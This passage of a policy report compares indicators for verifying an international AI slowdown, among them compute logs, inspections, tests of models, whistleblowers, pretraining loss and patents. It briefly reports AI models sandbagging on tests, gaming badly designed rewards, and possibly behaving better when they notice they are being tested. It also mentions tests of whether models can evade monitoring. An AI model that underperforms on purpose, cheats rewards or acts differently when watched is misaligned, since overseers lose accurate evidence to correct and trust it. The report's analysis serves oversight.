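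A simpler kind of report covers a company's whole computing budget. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job on its chips and publish, perhaps every two weeks, how much computing went to serving customers, to safety and to improving capabilities. In their illustration, a slowdown cuts the share for capabilities from about two-thirds to 20%. The same logs could show whether a company had used a new model in its research during a waiting period.

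Dean and Larsen concede that a determined company could cheat their basic method by renting chips elsewhere or labeling capability research as safety work. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing, one allowed to use 20% for capabilities could be using 26%, nearly a third more than the limit. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would count doubtful cases as capability work, since wrongly restricting a harmless project does less harm than missing a harmful one.

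### Inspectors, tests and informants

Inspectors inside a data centre can count chips, examine the wiring and compare the logs with what the staff tell them. Other industries already have on-site inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept them full-time at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, according to Scher. The record between governments is less encouraging. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, with no right of refusal, but no member has ever done so. AI inspections would also expose valuable secrets, because inspectors might want to examine model weights, which spies would want to steal.

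Outside testing is the most direct way to see what a model can do, and developers already submit to some of it. It fails if the developer withholds its best model or if the model performs badly on purpose (sandbagging). The capabilities relevant to AI research are also improving fast and getting harder to measure, the evaluation group METR has warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Scher suggests also using tests to look for gains that a developer's declared work can't explain.

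Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them close to ready. Scher points to the American financial regulator's programme, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For AI, governments could also offer asylum to informants' families.

Whether whistleblowers expose a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each person in a project had a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that someone would report it that year would be 92% for a project of 500 people and 22% for a project of 50. People in loyal or frightened teams don't act independently of each other, so the real chances could be much lower. Whistleblowing will also become less reliable as AI systems take over more of the research, because a secret project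 will need fewer people.

### Why a compute cap weakens with time

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continues, the training compute needed to match a model that takes 10^26 operations today will be

10^26 ÷ 6^(years from now).

| Years from now | Operations for the same result | H100s for a 90-day run |
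|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | About 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | About 5,400 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | About 900 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | About 150 |

Within about eight months, the run would need fewer than 10,000 H100s, the scale for which published analysis of detection exists. After two years, it would fit in a corner of an ordinary data centre. Governments could lower the cap, but a tenfold cut would offset only about 15 months of progress at this rate.

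The table probably exaggerates the decline. A slowdown that restricted research would also slow the gains in efficiency. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some gains appear only in large runs. In an example with invented numbers, the same improvement makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. A developer with few chips therefore can't count on the full sixfold gain every year. Baker and colleagues still conclude that no verification system can hold back a fixed capability indefinitely, and that the purpose of verification should be to give society time to prepare.

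### What Kaplan would measure

The problem is already visible at the frontier. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of pre-training. It is the average of

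−ln(probability the model gave to the text that actually came next),

so a lower loss means a better model.

Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each, the threshold in California's and New York's frontier AI laws. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that threshold in a single training run, even if nothing restricted its research. He attributes this to algorithmic progress, though he considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research overall.

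Kaplan values loss as a research tool and an early warning, but sees three problems with using it as a limit. One is that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The table lists the loss of OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
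|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that loss also can't yet be used to rank companies, because each measures it on its own data.

Developers could also make their models' loss look worse without losing much business, since customers don't pay for low loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They think competent auditors would catch anything so crude, and they still support a limit on loss as one part of a slowdown. They worry more that companies would keep finding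 better algorithms they weren't allowed to use, then leap ahead when the limit ended.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pre-training could make models less safe by pushing developers towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Among four recent Claude models that went through later training together, misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 on Anthropic's scale for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan is right to call this result preliminary, since the largest model was also the best at noticing that it was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason.

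Kaplan would keep tracking loss but add a general capability score taken after all training ends, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators inside each company would check the results on unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to admitting such evaluators, but no Chinese developer appears to have done so. These measures could support an international slowdown only if developers in both the US and China took part.

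### The case for watching compute anyway

In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the user backslashN argued that Anthropic's disclosure was bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might already be enough to train dangerous models, or might be soon.

Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Anthropic's statement covers most of its 2026 models, so the strongest ones may have used more. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 might have taken 3 × 10^26 operations, in which case methods three times as efficient would still need 10^26 to match it. These are an outsider's guesses, but the reasoning is sound, because a cap is meant to stop the next dangerous model, and last year's requirements don't determine how much compute that model will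 need.

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wants to keep the legal threshold but lower it. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers since June, and that McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

The best argument for monitoring compute is that it remains useful even if the limit applies to something else. Harack and colleagues point out that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. If the two countries limited a capability score instead, inspectors could test the models that a developer gave them, but they would need to monitor the developer's chips to know whether it had trained a better one. Although compute is becoming a worse measure of a model's capability, monitoring chips remains the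 best way to find hidden training. A sensible agreement would probably limit capabilities and use chips to check for undeclared training.

### Patents by the same standard

If a slowdown began in January 2027, the first patent applications filed during it would generally become public around July 2028. The 2028 publications would include applications filed before and after the slowdown began, so 2029 would be the first full year of publications from the slowdown. WIPO would report on that year in mid-2030 if it kept its present schedule. In Gan's example, an agreement that began on the same date would stop being worthwhile in late July 2028, about when the first applications became public.

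Even with no delay, a change in filings would be hard to interpret. AI filings could fall because companies had slowed down, because they had decided to keep more inventions secret, or because China had stopped subsidising patents. They could rise because companies were patenting older research, or because engineers who could no longer work on frontier models had moved to products. A secret project would presumably file no patents, so its work would not show up in the filings.

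The value of a piece of evidence depends on how much likelier it is under one explanation than under the other:

odds of compliance afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if complying ÷ chance of the evidence if cheating).

Suppose an American official thinks China is equally likely to be complying or cheating, and that filings have a 40% chance of falling if China complies and a 30% chance if it cheats. A fall would raise the official's estimate of the probability of compliance from 50% to only 57%. Reasonable people could choose figures for which a fall would lower the estimate. A government that knew its rival was watching the count could also tell state-owned companies to file less.

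### Papers and patents in arms control

Patents might still help inspectors decide where to look, as published research already does for nuclear inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs a database called the Open Source Information System. Krawec explains that it collects news reports, government publications, social media posts and scientific articles twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts confirm or discard each item and use the results in yearly reviews of national nuclear programmes. They compare the results with what governments declare and what inspectors find, so no conclusion has to rest on published sources alone.

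This approach has uncovered violations. In the early 2000s the agency noticed publications by current and former staff of Egypt's atomic energy authority that pointed to undeclared nuclear work. When inspectors followed up, Egypt acknowledged unreported material and experiments. The amounts were small, and the agency didn't conclude that Egypt had a weapons programme.

Krawec proposes a version of the database for AI that would include patents, research papers, company announcements and shipping records. Krawec doesn't list patents among the agency's own sources. Independent researchers could build the AI database without any government's consent, so Krawec rates it as highly feasible, though its coverage would be incomplete. Scher is more cautious about open sources in general and expects them to mainly catch rule-breakers who aren't trying to hide.

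Biological weapons have no equivalent inspectorate. Members of the 1972 treaty exchange yearly declarations, which are meant to list recent publications from biological defence laboratories, but the most important discoveries came from other sources. Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected in 1989, revealed the scale of the Soviet programme. In the 1990s, UN inspectors in Iraq relied partly on suppliers' records of the bacterial growth medium the country had imported.

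Patents have played a small part here. In 2003 the Sunshine Project, a campaign group, objected to a new US Army patent on a canister fired from a rifle. The claims listed biological agents, along with smoke and dyes, among the substances the canister could spray, and the group argued that this violated the treaty. The patent was a fair reason to ask the Army what it was doing, but it didn't show that anyone had built such a weapon.

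### Patents as leads

Patents are most useful for verification because they name people and organisations. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers worldwide may be relevant to frontier AI, and inspectors who wanted to interview some of them could use inventors' names to help compile a list. Patents also describe technical problems that an organisation has worked on. High-Flyer, the investment firm related to DeepSeek, holds patents on running large computing clusters, which is unusual for an investment firm. Searching for such patents could lead inspectors to unfamiliar organisations, and the inventors' names could connect companies that appear separate.

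Inspectors would need to narrow their search. Suppose 100,000 organisations have AI patents, five of them run secret projects, and a screening program flags three of the five along with 1% of the rest. Inspectors would have about 1,000 false leads and three real ones. If they screened only the 2,000 organisations with patents on large-scale training, and all five were among them, the same program would produce about 20 false leads and the same three real ones. Inspectors could check those 23 or so leads against chip purchases and electricity records.

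Even then, patents would mostly show what people were working on before they had something to hide. An inventor who suddenly stops filing might have joined a secret project, but might also have retired, changed jobs or moved into management. At most, a gap in filings would be a reason to ask why, as the disappearance of fission papers was for Flyorov in 1942.

### The indicators compared

The ratings in this table are judgements, and the rows are ordered roughly from least to most informative about the frontier. The delay is the time between the activity and when an outsider could use the evidence. Several rows assume access that no international agreement yet provides.

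| Indicator | Delay | Ease of manipulation | Closeness to frontier capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI patent grants | Usually two years or more | Easy, through subsidies or faster examination | Very low |
| AI patent applications | About 18 months | Easy, by filing more or nothing | Low |
| Research papers | Weeks to years | Easy, by withholding results | Low to moderate |
| Satellite images and power use | Days to months | Moderate, by hiding or splitting up sites | Low to moderate, since they show capacity only |
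| Chip inventories | Weeks to months | Hard for new chips, easier for older or smuggled ones | Moderate |
| Compute used in a training run | Days, with monitoring equipment | Hard with that equipment, easy without it | Moderate and falling |
| Audited division of a company's compute | About two weeks | Moderate, by mislabelling research | Moderate, as a measure of pace |
| Whistleblowers | Unpredictable | Moderate, by intimidation or by telling fewer people | Depends on what the person knows |
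| Pretraining loss | Days after pre-training | Easy without auditors | Moderate to high, but misses reinforcement learning |
| Tests of released models | Days after release, perhaps months after training | Moderate, by holding back the best model | High for released models only |
| Outside tests of unreleased models | Days to weeks after training | Moderate, by hiding a model or through sandbagging | Highest |
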